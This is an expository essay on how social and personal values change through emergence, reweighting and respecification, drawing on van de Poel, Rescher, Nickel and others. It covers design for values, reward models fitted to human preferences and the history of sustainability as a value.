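# How values change: new values, new weights and new specifications

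## What values are and why designers began to ask how they change

Value change is a shift over time in the general standards people use to judge what is good or desirable, such as safety, privacy or fairness. It can take at least three forms. In emergence, a new value appears in a society, as sustainability did in energy policy in the late twentieth century. In reweighting, people keep their values but change how much each counts against the others, as when a public that has long cared about both privacy and security comes to put security first. In respecification, people keep a value but revise what it requires in practice, as when legislators who already cared about animal welfare ban a type of cage they used to permit. Psychologists and sociologists have studied changing values for decades. Engineers later took up the subject because a power grid or a database can outlast the values of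 the people who ordered it. It now also concerns developers of artificial intelligence, because they fit models to data about what people value and use those models to steer other systems.

### Values, preferences, norms and requirements

Van de Poel and Taebi point out in *Value Change in Energy Systems* (2022) that "value" has no generally accepted definition. The psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky proposed an influential one in 1987. They defined values as concepts or beliefs that concern desirable end states or behaviours, transcend specific situations, guide how people select or evaluate behaviour and events, and are ordered by relative importance.

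The third part most clearly separates a value from a preference. A preference ranks options for one person, such as one car above another, while a value applies to cars, medicines and bridges alike and supplies a reason that other people can recognise. In slides that KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, has put online, Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, offers a test. He asks whether a quality gives someone a reason to respond favourably to the thing that has it, even if other reasons might outweigh it. A car's safety does, but its being red probably does not, although plenty of buyers like red. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, take a similar line from the American pragmatist John Dewey, who held that desiring something only raises the question of whether it is desirable. They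 define values as evaluative devices that people carry over from earlier experience and share, to some extent, with the rest of their society.

We use values to judge things as better or worse, and norms to prescribe or forbid actions. A design requirement is narrower still. It is a property that a product must have, stated concretely enough for an engineer to check. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European digital farming project IoF2020, gives an example in which the value is autonomy, one norm is to refrain from manipulating users' decisions, and one requirement is that the system always show the available options.

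Van de Poel calls such a chain a value hierarchy. His best-known illustration, which the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports from a lecture, is housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm that serves it is enough living space. That norm leads to the requirements of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. The floor figure, less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, applied to battery cages, which the European Union has since banned. Designers can also read the chain upwards, asking what purpose each requirement serves.

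None of these steps is a deduction. People can agree on animal welfare but disagree about which norms follow from it, or agree on "enough space" but disagree about the number. The institute's report also objected that the diagram omits a step, because designers must first decide what they take the value to mean. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, calls this step conceptualisation and distinguishes it from specification, which translates the value into norms and requirements for a particular context. Designers of a health app who understand privacy as secrecy will have the app collect as little personal data as possible, while those who understand it as control will build a screen on which users decide who sees what. Van de Poel suggested in the lecture that the hierarchy can help to show whether stakeholders disagree about the meaning of a value, a norm or requirement, or a trade-off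 between values. It can also show which of these has changed over time.

### Personal values and social values

Psychologists and sociologists often mean different things by "value", and van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, separates two notions. The choice between them determines which kinds of change are possible.

Many psychologists treat values as fairly stable principles that people acquire while growing up and that form part of their character. Schwartz counts ten basic values and considers them universal because he thinks they meet needs that every human group has. If he is right, no new value can appear, and only the relative importance of the ten can change. It changes in a pattern, since some values reinforce each other and others conflict. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argues that people form their values mainly before adulthood, so a society's values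 change mostly as younger generations replace older ones. The evidence for this stability is mixed, and Van de Poel cites studies suggesting that adults' values can change with migration, education, terrorist attacks or a financial crisis.

Sociologists more often use "values" to mean standards that exist between people. A social value binds even people who do not hold it, because others expect them to respect it and may punish them or demand an explanation if they do not. People can rarely ignore such a value, though they can promote it, pretend to support it, or openly defy it and face some consequences.

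People's own values can conflict completely with the norms they follow. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes what people believe to be good from what they believe others believe to be good, and she describes a condition called pluralistic ignorance in which the second kind of belief governs conduct. If every member of a group believes that all the others follow a norm and think one ought to follow it, then very probably everyone will follow it, even if each of them privately dislikes it and thinks it wrong. Because the matter is difficult or taboo to discuss, nobody discovers that the others agree, and each person expects to suffer for deviating alone.

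Van de Poel borrows Bicchieri's example of female genital cutting. Surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso found low support for the practice although it was widespread. This pattern is common in the UNICEF data that Bicchieri used, but not universal. In Chad support and prevalence were both around 45%, and in Yemen support (41%) exceeded prevalence (22.6%). The percentages show a gap between private opinion and practice, but not what people believe about their neighbours, which the explanation depends on. Part of the gap could also come from changes in opinion over time, because prevalence includes women whose families had them cut many years earlier. Bicchieri was writing about norms, and van de Poel extends the argument to values by analogy. The extension seems reasonable, and it implies that a society can have a value that none of its members would endorse if asked separately. Such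 a value might collapse once people learn what the others think, even if nobody's personal values change.

Far more can change under the sociological notion of values than under Schwartz's. New values can arise in a group, people can come to understand a value differently, and a value can gain or lose importance or adherents. Van de Poel treats the two notions as compatible. He argues that social values change only through what individuals do, and that individuals respond both to their own values and to those they expect others to enforce.

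### Whether values have changed, and whether for the better

His main case, the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands, combines the two notions. When the pill arrived there, around 1963, a conservative sexual morality was still the public standard, but many people's personal values had already begun to shift. The pill made it easier to act on them. It was also less of a taboo than the condom, which had been available for centuries, because women could take it for medical reasons and its use was not directly connected with having sex. Family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because unreliable ones might lead to more abortions, and the pill's reliability removed that objection. By 1976 about 40% of Dutch women used it, and van de Poel doubts that all of them wanted looser morals. In his account, the public standard changed through the sum of many such decisions, a good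 number of them made for other reasons.

This account is descriptive and covers what people valued, when that changed and why. Whether the change was for the better is a normative question, and van de Poel lists four possible verdicts: moral progress, moral regress, neutral change, or uncertainty, because the people judging are not sure enough what the right values are. He holds that the descriptive and normative questions are largely independent. A reader could accept the whole explanation above and still either deplore or welcome the sexual revolution. People's reasons at the time may have some bearing on the verdict, but they do not decide it.

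Philosophers also ask whether moral values themselves can change, or only people's views of them. Those who reduce values to desires can easily say yes, since desires change, but they struggle to explain how anyone could criticise a change. Many of them therefore appeal to refined desires, such as those a person would have if fully informed. Realists, who take values to exist independently of anyone's mind, can readily explain such criticism, but their view leaves little room for values to change. Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good. The question then is when people are justified in revising those beliefs, for instance after new information or experience.

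In the case of the pill, he thinks that people's views changed but what is morally acceptable did not, because he sees no obvious factor that would justify such a change. This is disputable, since reliable contraception removed a serious risk, and anyone who bases sexual norms on consequences could count that as such a factor. Even then, the change would be in what an older value, such as avoiding harm, requires of people, and would not involve a new value. Emergence, reweighting and respecification are descriptive categories, so placing a change in one of them does not imply approval or condemnation.

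### Design for values and the Delft project

Designers cannot ignore the normative question. Van de Poel observes that some people find it important to treat those of another race or gender differently, but this does not justify building discrimination into a product. Design for values is his umbrella term for methods that systematically build morally important values into new products, services and systems from the design stage on. The oldest of these methods, value sensitive design, goes back to work that Batya Friedman and colleagues began in the 1980s on how people interact with computers. Later ones include value-based engineering and privacy-by-design. They all assume that technology is not neutral, meaning that the values it serves depend on how engineers build it as well as how people use it.

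These methods long treated values as fixed, more because of how they work than from conviction. Designers consult the people a technology will affect, list the relevant values, define them and derive requirements from them. According to *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), these approaches tend to establish the values and their meaning at one point in the process. Builders need settled requirements before they start. Psychologists who regard values as stable traits shared the assumption that values are fixed, as did a philosophical tradition that often took morality to be unchangeable.

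Problems arise later, when the product is in use. Van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, noted that writers on value sensitive design had paid little attention to how values may change while people adopt and use a system. The European Research Council funded a five-year project under his direction (TU Delft, *2.5 million euro ERC grant for Ibo van de Poel*). The project's official objective, published on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes value change after the design stage as a "blind spot" of the field. It cites energy and transport systems whose designers did not yet treat sustainability as a central value. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *How to Ensure that Changing Norms and Values Are Embedded* (2019) gives the example of the internet, whose early developers wanted to keep everything that anyone posted so that nothing would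 be lost. People now want a right to be forgotten, which the system is poorly equipped to provide.

The Delft researchers set out to classify value changes, find the mechanisms behind them and develop designs that could cope with them. They have differed somewhat on how common such changes are. Van der Weij and colleagues write that new values emerge "all the time", while the announcement of the project's white paper, the Delft Design for Values Institute's *How to deal with value change as a designer/engineer?* (2023), describes values as "relatively stable" with occasional changes. The answer depends largely on what counts as a new value. The team also built tools to investigate the question, including ValueMonitor, which traces values in written sources even where the texts don't name them. *Design for changing values*, a CORDIS progress report on the project, raises the possibility that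 an AI system could trace value change in society by itself and adapt to it.

### Learned value models

A system of that sort would need a learned value model, which is a component or separate model that developers fit to human data so that it predicts or scores what people value. The data are most often choices. To train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and adjust the reward model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) sets out the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. If people have given ratings, developers can fit the scores to the ratings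 directly. If there is only text, developers can use what people write or say to estimate which values they put first. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reviews this line of work.

An ordinary reward model produces a single number without identifying any values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) makes the values explicit. In one of its simulations, a car drives through a grid of roads, and the values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). The program uses simulated people's comparisons of pairs of journeys to learn a scoring function for each value and, for each group of people, a set of weights that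 add up to one. A journey's overall score for a group is the weighted sum of its scores on the three values.

The researchers, however, supplied the three values. Noriega and Plaza's procedure for building values into AI systems, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, likewise starts with a list of value labels, which stakeholders agree on and engineers then turn into goals and scoring functions. The Delft group had questioned much the same starting point in design for values, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues themselves acknowledge that values are socially emergent and keep evolving. A model fitted to last year's choices may work well enough while people's values stay the same. If those values change, its developers have to know which of the three kinds of change (emergence, reweighting or respecification) the model must be able to represent, and whether it could represent one kind as another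 without serious error.

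## How researchers have classified changes in values

Emergence, reweighting and respecification condense longer lists of value changes. Philosophers made those lists at first to forecast how American values would change, and later to help engineers design for change. Several changes on the lists fit none of the three categories well. The lists also sort changes by their results, whereas other researchers sort them by their causes.

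### Rescher's list

*A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) summarises the categories that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher set out in "The Study of Value Change" (1967). The first two are the acquisition and abandonment of values. Redistribution is a change in who holds a value within a society, as when a concern for wilderness spreads from a few hikers to most voters. In rescaling, people rank some values higher or lower relative to others. In redeployment, they extend a value to things it did not cover before. Restandardisation is a change in the scale on which people judge how well something achieves a value. For example, a town that has always wanted clean water may start to call water clean only if it contains far less lead than before.

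In 1965 and 1966, Rescher and another philosopher, Kurt Baier, directed a project at the University of Pittsburgh on how technology might alter American values by the year 2000. Participants considered twenty possible developments, including household robots, weather control and fertility control. According to *Values and the Future*, Reason magazine's review of the resulting 1969 book, Rescher and Baier ultimately hoped to help steer social change in directions compatible with people's deepest values. In the book, Rescher added emphasis, de-emphasis and "implementation retargetting" to his list. The last label suggests a change in the concrete aims people set in pursuit of a value.

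Emphasis and de-emphasis fit Rescher's view that anyone who really holds a value is prepared to spend time, money or effort on it, or at least to speak up for it. Critics therefore tend to attack how much someone invests in a value rather than the value itself. A woman's friends may think she is too thrifty without objecting to thrift itself. The reviewer complained, fairly, that Rescher gave no technique for measuring such investments.

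Rescher expected patriotism, self-reliance and economic security, among other values, to come under strain. The reviewer warned libertarian readers of a prediction that social accountability might rise while individualism and property rights fell. Rescher had a category for newly acquired values, but a reader in 1969 would have recognised every value in the forecasts that the review mentions. It is easier to guess whether a known value will rise or fall than to name one that nobody holds yet. In *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000*, Rescher (1967) also thought that the largest gap in knowledge was how values pass from one generation to the next, because the institutions that used to teach socially useful values had declined.

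The sociologist Robin Williams wrote a chapter on change and stability in value systems for Rokeach's *Understanding human values* (1979). In his part of *Values*, an encyclopedia entry written with Albert, he noted that the word "values" may refer to likes, wants, duties, aversions and much else. If the word is used that broadly, every new want would count as a new value.

Some classifications are much coarser than Rescher's. In its glossary entry *value change*, the intergovernmental biodiversity platform IPBES distinguishes only between a modification of people's values and a change in how they prioritise them in particular contexts. "Modification" has to cover nearly everything Rescher separated except changes in rank and emphasis.

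### Van de Poel's five types

In *Design for value change*, van de Poel proposed a taxonomy of value change for designers and technical features that help a product cope with change. Van de Poel and Taebi restate the taxonomy's five types: the emergence of new values, changes in which values are relevant to a technology, changes in the relative importance of values, new conceptualisations of a value, and changes in how people specify values and embody them in technology.

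Van der Weij and colleagues give an example of each type. Sustainability emerged as a new value in energy policy. Health, an existing value, became relevant to wind turbine design when studies found that the noise could harm the mental health of people living nearby. Priorities changed in car design, where designers at first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers and gradually paid more attention to cyclists and pedestrians. Privacy was reconceptualised, as people used to understand it mainly in terms of physical space and now more often think of their data. The example of a change in specification is the ban on battery cages, which need not mean that the public had come to care more about animal welfare or to understand it differently.

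These types correspond to different parts of the value hierarchy. A new value starts a new chain. A change of relevance applies an existing value to a product for which designers had not considered it. A change in priority affects which value prevails when two conflict. New conceptualisations and specifications alter the steps within a single chain.

Designers need to tell the types apart because a precaution against one may not work against another. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend adaptable products, such as apps with settings that users can change, and products that people can use in several ways, such as a thermostat that also works by hand. They also recommend "value robustness", meaning that a design would still be good enough if people came to prioritise, conceptualise or specify the relevant values differently. That definition covers three of the five types, but not a value that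 nobody had considered. For a new value of that kind, designers have to rely on products they can alter and on monitoring people's values after launch, both of which the group also suggests.

Several types of value change can occur in a single technology. Van de Poel and Taebi summarise a study of digital energy platforms by Irene Niet and colleagues, who found that sustainability had gained priority, that security had broadened to include cybersecurity, and that control over digital technology had become relevant. The platforms combine energy systems with digital ones, and designers have to consider values from both fields.

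The Delft researchers do not always apply the types consistently. Van der Weij and colleagues cite the wind turbines as evidence that new values emerge "all the time", but later classify the same case as a change of relevance. They also describe truth and harm prevention as new values on social media, though truth is an old value that people began to apply to decisions about which posts a platform should allow. New values are common if emergence includes cases like these, but much rarer if it requires a standard that a society did not have before.

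### What the three kinds leave out

The table compares the two lists with the three kinds of change. The matches are approximate, and the last four rows show changes that either fall outside the three kinds or are counted within them.

| Kind of change | Rescher (1967 and 1969) | Van de Poel (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Acquisition | Emergence of new values |
| Reweighting | Rescaling, emphasis, de-emphasis | Change in relative importance |
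| Respecification | Restandardisation, implementation retargeting | Change in specification |
| Reconceptualisation | No separate entry | New conceptualisation |
| Change of relevance | Redeployment | Change in which values are relevant |
| Abandonment | Abandonment | No separate entry |
| Spread from group to group | Redistribution | No separate entry |

Reconceptualisation is most similar to respecification, because in both the value stays the same while its practical requirements change. However, reconceptualisation usually affects more areas. A new understanding of privacy can change the requirements for phones, hospitals and offices at once, while the ban on battery cages changed the requirements only for hen housing.

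A change of relevance is harder to classify. In the turbine case, people learned something about turbines, but they did not need to care more about health or revise their idea of it. Rescher's redeployment seems broader, since it could also include extending moral concern from humans to animals. Such an extension changes what the concern requires of people, so one could equally call it a respecification.

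Abandoning a value differs in practice from giving it very little weight, although it can look like a reweighting to zero. A minor value can still decide a case in which nothing else is at stake, but an abandoned value cannot because people no longer see it as a reason. Van de Poel and Taebi mention that a value may lose relevance, but none of the five types is specifically for a value's disappearance.

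The spread of a value from group to group is easy to mistake for reweighting. Suppose half of a population gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and security 0.3, while the other half does the reverse. The average weight of privacy is 0.5. If the group that puts security first grows to 80% of the population, perhaps because some people switched groups or an older generation died, the average falls to 0.38, although the weights within each group are the same as before. Readers of a survey that published only the averages could not distinguish this from a general loss of interest in privacy. Van de Poel's account of social values, unlike his list for designers, allows for a change in the number of adherents.

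### Nickel's objection and the birth control pill

Philip Nickel, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, returned to Rescher's list because he thought later writers had neglected its variety. He objects to what he calls the Simple Change Model. In this model, values come in more or less coherent groups, or value schemes, and the great majority of people in a society drop one scheme and adopt another. Nickel accepts that values come in schemes, though he adds that people can live with a good deal of incoherence. He rejects the idea that everyone normally makes the same switch.

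Nickel illustrates the model with a familiar story about the sexual revolution. A society starts with a scheme that includes chastity and fidelity and ends with one that includes sexual freedom and expression, and the birth control pill is one of the causes of the change. In its simplest form, his diagram shows five people who all switch schemes when the pill arrives.

Nickel finds traces of the model in several fields. The philosopher Robert Baker argues that laws regulating dissection in nineteenth-century England helped change how people saw the dead, and he treats acceptance by the wider community as a mark of a moral revolution. Geoffrey Brennan and his co-authors, in *Explaining Norms*, come closest to stating the model outright. They argue that new norms replace older ones when enough people accept different rules, and their main example is the Scandinavian shift from a formal to an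 informal word for "you". Nickel notes that some speakers may have adopted the informal word because they could no longer talk naturally without it, even though they still personally valued formality.

Few writers defend the model in full, and Nickel says that most assume it only weakly or suggest it through their examples. His criticism is therefore more useful as a warning about such examples than as a refutation of a theory. A historian who reports that "society" moved from one scheme to another, for instance, may have left out people who started with a different scheme.

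Nickel adds two other patterns. In emergent value change, a group adopts the values of a new activity without displacing anything its members valued before, as when teenagers in the 1990s learned to value open access on the early internet. In differential value change, parts of a population change in different ways, so that one group moves from VS1 to VS2, in his notation, while another moves from VS3 to VS4.

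Nickel's main example of differential change is the arrival of the pill in the United States. Van de Poel had used the pill to explain how a public standard of sexual morality loosened in the Netherlands. Nickel points out that many African Americans and evangelicals did not make the transition described in the usual American story. Black Americans had regained control over having children only recently, after the end of slavery, and that control was precarious. They encountered the pill as one of several technologies for limiting births, including forced sterilisation, that helped to stigmatise Black fertility. Some Americans could see the pill mainly as a source of freedom, while others had reason to suspect that it was a means of limiting their numbers.

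Nickel bases this account on historical scholarship and offers it as a plausible example. He concedes that the schemes before and after the change are hard to label precisely, which leaves the case open to another reading. Perhaps both groups valued deciding for themselves whether to have children, but one needed access to contraception and the other needed protection from coercion. The groups would then differ partly in what this shared value required in their circumstances, and their values would have diverged less than Nickel suggests. On either reading, a single description of American values before and after the pill would be misleading.

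Averages can hide differential change. If two groups of equal size give privacy weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first rises to 0.9 while the second falls to 0.1, the average is still 0.5. Nickel discusses a similar pattern, network polarisation, in which people on social media mainly meet views like their own and groups that differed moderately drift far apart. He notes that scholars still dispute the mechanism. In his account, people hardly notice the change in themselves at first, and conflict begins when members of the two groups confront each other.

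Nickel's patterns are compatible with van de Poel's five types. Van de Poel classifies what happens to a value, while Nickel asks who changes, where they start, and whether the new values displace old ones. A new value could emerge in one group while another group reweights the values it already has. Nickel leaves open whether the unit that changes is a person or a person in a particular setting. For example, many employees accept automated monitoring at work that they would resent at home, and the two attitudes conflict when they start working from home. He also says researchers still have to test his categories against historical and future cases.

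### Classifying changes by their causes

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six mechanisms by which technology changes moral beliefs and practices, and groups them into three domains. In the decisional domain, technology can affect how people make morally loaded decisions by adding options or changing the costs of a decision. In the relational domain, it can make new relationships possible, change the burdens and expectations within existing ones, or shift the balance of power between the people involved. In the perceptual domain, it can change how people see a situation through new information, mental models or metaphors. Danaher and Sætra do not claim that the list is complete, and they discuss how the mechanisms interact and produce further effects.

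The pill could come under several of these headings. It gave women a new option, made sex outside marriage less risky, and gave women more control over a decision that had partly depended on men. Moral concepts may also shape a technology's effects, as the reply *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* argues, using "reproductive autonomy" and "brain death" as examples. Mechanical ventilators and transplant medicine raised questions about patients on life support that families and doctors had never had to answer. The concept of brain death took on its moral implications as people dealt with those technologies.

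Sociologists who have theorised about value change have also concentrated on its causes, though Steinert (2023), in *Interdisciplinary Value Theory*, finds astonishingly little sociological theory on the subject. One exception is a model that Pat Hutcheon proposed in 1972, in which people's surroundings change, old ways of thinking no longer solve their problems, and new knowledge then transforms their values. Steinert observes that she does not explain how the last step works. The political scientist Dennis Chong, who gives more detail about individuals, argues that people adjust their values when material rewards or the prospect of social acceptance give them reason to, although their existing dispositions can slow the process.

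Researchers can classify the same change by both its cause and its result. In Ronald Inglehart's theory, the cause is economic development, which makes people more secure. The result is mostly a reweighting, because Inglehart thinks virtually everyone values freedom but puts material needs first when resources are scarce. The change is also what Rescher calls a redistribution, since the new priorities spread mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

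Causal accounts can leave out the people whose values change. Nickel criticises what he calls the Bypass Model, which explains a society's values by external forces without specifying what happens in individuals. Nigel Pleasants has argued in its favour. He absorbed racist and homophobic attitudes while growing up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s and later lost them, but cannot remember a moment when he gave them up. He concludes that the main explanation must lie in social structure, because experiences of changing one's mind are too rare and unmemorable to account for large moral changes.

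Nickel replies that people may adjust in such ordinary ways that they do not remember doing so. He adds that perplexity about what to do helps to explain outcomes that remain tentative or arbitrary, such as the differing responses of users and governments to polarisation on social media, which external forces alone cannot easily explain. In a joint paper on the early pregnancy test, the pill and brain death, van de Poel and his co-authors likewise argue that moral uncertainty helps to explain why new technologies are so disruptive. These arguments show that individual experience can matter, but Nickel regards how much it matters as an empirical question that they do not settle.

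Classifying value changes by cause helps people anticipate them. Designers who know that a product will add an option or shift power between its users can sketch what people might come to value and consult the people it would affect. But they cannot derive a prediction from the classification alone. Van de Poel holds that there are no general laws of value change, only mechanisms that recur in particular cases, and that nobody can assume a given mechanism is at work in a new case.

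Classifying changes in values by their result helps in comparing records of people's values. Engineers can also use the classification to decide whether to redesign a product for a new value, rebalance existing ones or alter a single requirement. Developers of a learned value model face a similar choice about which part of the model to change. Van de Poel and Taebi acknowledge that such a classification does not settle what caused a change or how to describe a particular case. Anna Melnyk, for instance, rejects the description of the energy transition as a move from economic values to sustainability. She argues that people have reinterpreted both prosperity and sustainability.

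Neither sort of classification can replace the other, because one cause can have several results. A historian who knows that the pill made contraception reliable still does not know whether Dutch couples acquired a new value of sexual freedom, began to rank an existing one above chastity, or revised their view of what fidelity required.

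## The emergence of new values

Emergence is the appearance of a value that a society did not previously hold. The value has to be new, meaning that no value people already held served the same purpose. It also has to be general and fairly widely shared, so one engineer's rule of thumb for one machine does not count. Both conditions are relative to a society and a period, so a value can emerge in one country long after it has become familiar in another.

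De Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin (2021) argue in *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies* that new values emerge relatively rarely, because many current values, such as beauty, truth, safety and human well-being, have a long history. A value that seems new in the history of a technology is often an old one that nobody had thought to apply to it.

### Newly relevant values

Engineers designed wind turbines mainly for sustainability, but the noise turned out to affect residents' health. Van der Weij and colleagues attribute the later addition of health to the design values to this new information. The residents could appeal to an existing standard, since people had complained for generations about factories that made them ill, and any planning official would have understood the objection.

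Early steamboats had a similar history. Their builders knew little about the danger of the boilers until several exploded. Although safety was not a new value, it then became a prime concern, and laws and technical codes followed.

One way to tell emergence from a change of relevance is to ask whether people could already have used the standard to judge something else. They could with health and with safety. This test also casts doubt on two of van de Poel and Taebi's examples of recent emergence, "energy justice" and "energy democracy". The phrases are new, and people may use them to develop requirements specific to energy. But people who had never heard of energy justice could still have called it unjust to put every power station next to a poor district.

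A turbine designer who had gone through all the familiar values could have thought of noise and health. A new value would have emerged only if living among the turbines had felt wrong to residents in a way they could not describe as noise, illness, an ugly view or a fall in house prices.

### From unease to a shared standard

Van de Poel and Kudina's account of emergence begins with what Dewey called an "indeterminate" situation, one that people find unsettling but whose problem they cannot yet identify. New technologies often create such situations as unintended by-products. People first respond with what Dewey called valuing, an immediate reaction such as anger, discomfort or enjoyment, which involves no reasoning.

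If the unease persists, people begin an inquiry. They try to work out what the problem is and what to do about it, using their existing values as hypotheses, and they test possible solutions by acting on them. Usually an existing value proves adequate after some reinterpretation, so no new value is added. Van de Poel and Kudina give the example of Jane, who is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She first wants to eat all four but hesitates because she values justice. On reflection, she decides that three slices for her and one for him would be just, since he is much less hungry. If the new interpretation applies only to that lunch, Van de Poel and Kudina call the change "value dynamism". If many people come to similar conclusions about other goods, and society starts to understand justice as distribution according to need, they call it "value adaptation".

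To show how a new value could emerge, Van de Poel and Kudina imagine a society in which justice is not yet a value. People who have food tend to keep it, and those who have none become dissatisfied or angry. The same person may have plenty one week and nothing the next. None of the society's existing values helps to settle the matter. Eventually some people try sharing, at first locally and occasionally, and find that it works better than everyone keeping their own food. They now have a proto-value, a judgement about what is desirable in one kind of troubling situation. It becomes a value when people generalise it, detaching it from the original situation and using it elsewhere. Van de Poel and Kudina expect this only if such situations keep recurring and other people who encounter them arrive at a similar answer.

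Van de Poel and Kudina consider the objection that people always judge new situations by values they already hold, which would make every new value an adaptation of an old one. They reply that feeling uneasy requires no values. People draw on existing values once the inquiry has begun, and those values can fail. They admit that such failures may be rare, but consider them "certainly not inconceivable".

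If the hungry people in the story are angry because they think the others have wronged them, they already have something close to a sense of justice, and the story assumes what it was meant to explain. If they are angry only because they want food, it is less clear why the inquiry should end in sharing rather than in theft or locked storehouses. Most of the answer is that fortunes change in the story, so people who expect to be hungry soon have a reason to try sharing. If the same families always went hungry, the others would lack that reason, and the new value would probably depend on how much trouble the hungry could cause. The story helps explain how a new value could emerge, but it doesn't show that any actual society acquired justice this way.

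A new value need not replace an old one. Nickel, using the example of teenagers on the early internet, describes two mechanisms. First, members of a generation encounter a technology at about the same stage of life, often before their values have settled, so they may have nothing comparable to give up. Second, a technology can create a niche, such as an online community, that is fairly insulated from home and work. Values can develop quickly there without clashing with those the same people hold elsewhere. Conflict comes later, when people in the niche encounter the wider culture. Young people who had come to regard open access as a matter of principle would eventually have to deal with musicians and publishers who depended on sales.

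Van de Poel and Kudina's account starts from unease, but Nickel's teenager was untroubled and liked the freedom and anonymity of life online. Nickel connects this example to their account by borrowing their distinction between valuing and values and pointing out that the initial reactions can be positive or negative. If he is right, people can arrive at a new value through attraction as well as unease, and researchers who look for new values only in controversies will miss some of them.

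### Forestry, disasters and the Brundtland report

Van de Poel and Kudina's real-world example of an emerging value is sustainability. Histories of the idea usually start in Saxony in 1713, when Hans Carl von Carlowitz, a senior mining official, published a manual on growing trees. He expected a shortage of timber, then a key resource. The Environment & Society Portal's *Hans Carl von Carlowitz and “Sustainability”* summarises his advice as cutting only as much wood as planned reforestation could replace. Foresters made this a guiding principle, and in English it became known as "sustained yield".

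Carlowitz may not deserve the credit. The German term was already in use in the 1650s, and Soentgen (2025) criticises histories that trace sustainability to him, deriving the idea instead from inheritance and usufruct, both important in Roman law. Usufruct is the right to use another person's property and keep what it yields, provided the property itself remains intact. Someone with usufruct of an orchard may pick the apples but not sell the trees for timber. Van de Poel and Kudina, drawing on the historian Du Pisani's *Sustainable development* (2006), note that Plato and the Roman writer Columella were already concerned about the damage that farming and mining could do to the earth.

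Although the idea is old, sustainability arguably emerged as a value in the twentieth century, because the earlier versions were rules for particular resources. Carlowitz's rule specified how many trees an official should fell, but it offered no grounds for objecting to a pesticide or a power station. Usufruct protected an owner from a tenant. Van de Poel and Kudina describe the early appeals to sustainability as local, ad hoc solutions and call the value at that stage an emerging proto-value. On this reading, sustainability remained a proto-value for more than two centuries.

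These histories seem to describe separate rules for separate resources, though the Roman law of usufruct, which covered many kinds of property, comes closest to an exception. If the forester's rule had been one application of a general standard, a sceptic could argue convincingly that people in the twentieth century only extended an existing value from forests to everything else, which would be a change of relevance on a very large scale.

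The wider standard could emerge only in response to a wider problem. Until the 1960s, most people in industrial countries thought of economic and technological development as steady progress. Van de Poel and Kudina list several shocks to this view, including the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the destruction of wildlife by pesticides, which Rachel Carson described in *Silent Spring* (1962), and the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. Television spread vivid images of the damage. By the 1970s, according to Du Pisani, the idea of continuous progress had lost much of its appeal. Chernobyl happened in 1986, when the new standard was already emerging, so it could have helped spread the value but could not have helped start it.

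In 1987 a United Nations commission under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland published *Our Common Future*. It defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Geopark Swabian Alb's *Sustainability in a historical context* sets this definition beside the forestry rule. The rule now applied globally, and to people's needs in general as well as the yield of a forest. People wanted development, especially in poor countries, but they had also begun to see limits to growth. The report joined development and conservation, which had seemed opposed, by making conservation a condition of development.

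Van de Poel and Kudina say that none of the existing values could deal with this problem alone. Their whole classification of the case depends on this claim, but they support it less fully than the rest of their argument. They mention clashes between efficiency and safety and between development and preservation, but do not show how people tried and failed to settle the matter with those values. The claim is still plausible. Health and safety, as people usually applied them, protected those already alive, while thrift concerned a household's own resources. None of these values would obviously have condemned a country that lived well by using up what people a century later would need. Melnyk's rival reading, that people reinterpreted prosperity and sustainability, could still be right for the period after the 1980s, since people can reinterpret a value only once they have it.

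### What text-mining found

De Wildt and colleagues tried to date the emergence of values using the titles, abstracts and keywords of academic articles. Counting the word "sustainability" would have missed some relevant articles, because authors can write about a value without naming it. The researchers give the example of an article on smart electricity meters that proposes combining readings from many households, a recognised way to protect privacy, but never mentions privacy in its title, abstract or keywords. Adding more search words can bring in irrelevant articles, since "private" may refer to ownership.

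The researchers therefore used a probabilistic topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. A topic in which "wind", "turbine" and "farm" have high probabilities is presumably about wind energy. Without guidance, the program finds the most prominent topics, which are often technologies, so the researchers chose "anchor words" in advance to guide it towards values.

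The researchers showed that the choice of anchors matters, using 21,731 articles on nuclear energy from the Scopus database. With "sustainability" as the only anchor, the topic filled up with words such as "economics" and "proliferation". Adding "renewable energy" improved the topic but tied it to one way of being sustainable, and the program left out 293 articles that used words such as "sustainable", including one about managing resources. The researchers settled on the near-synonyms "sustainability", "sustainable", "renewable", "durability" and "durable". With these anchors, none of the articles that the program left out contained any of the first three words.

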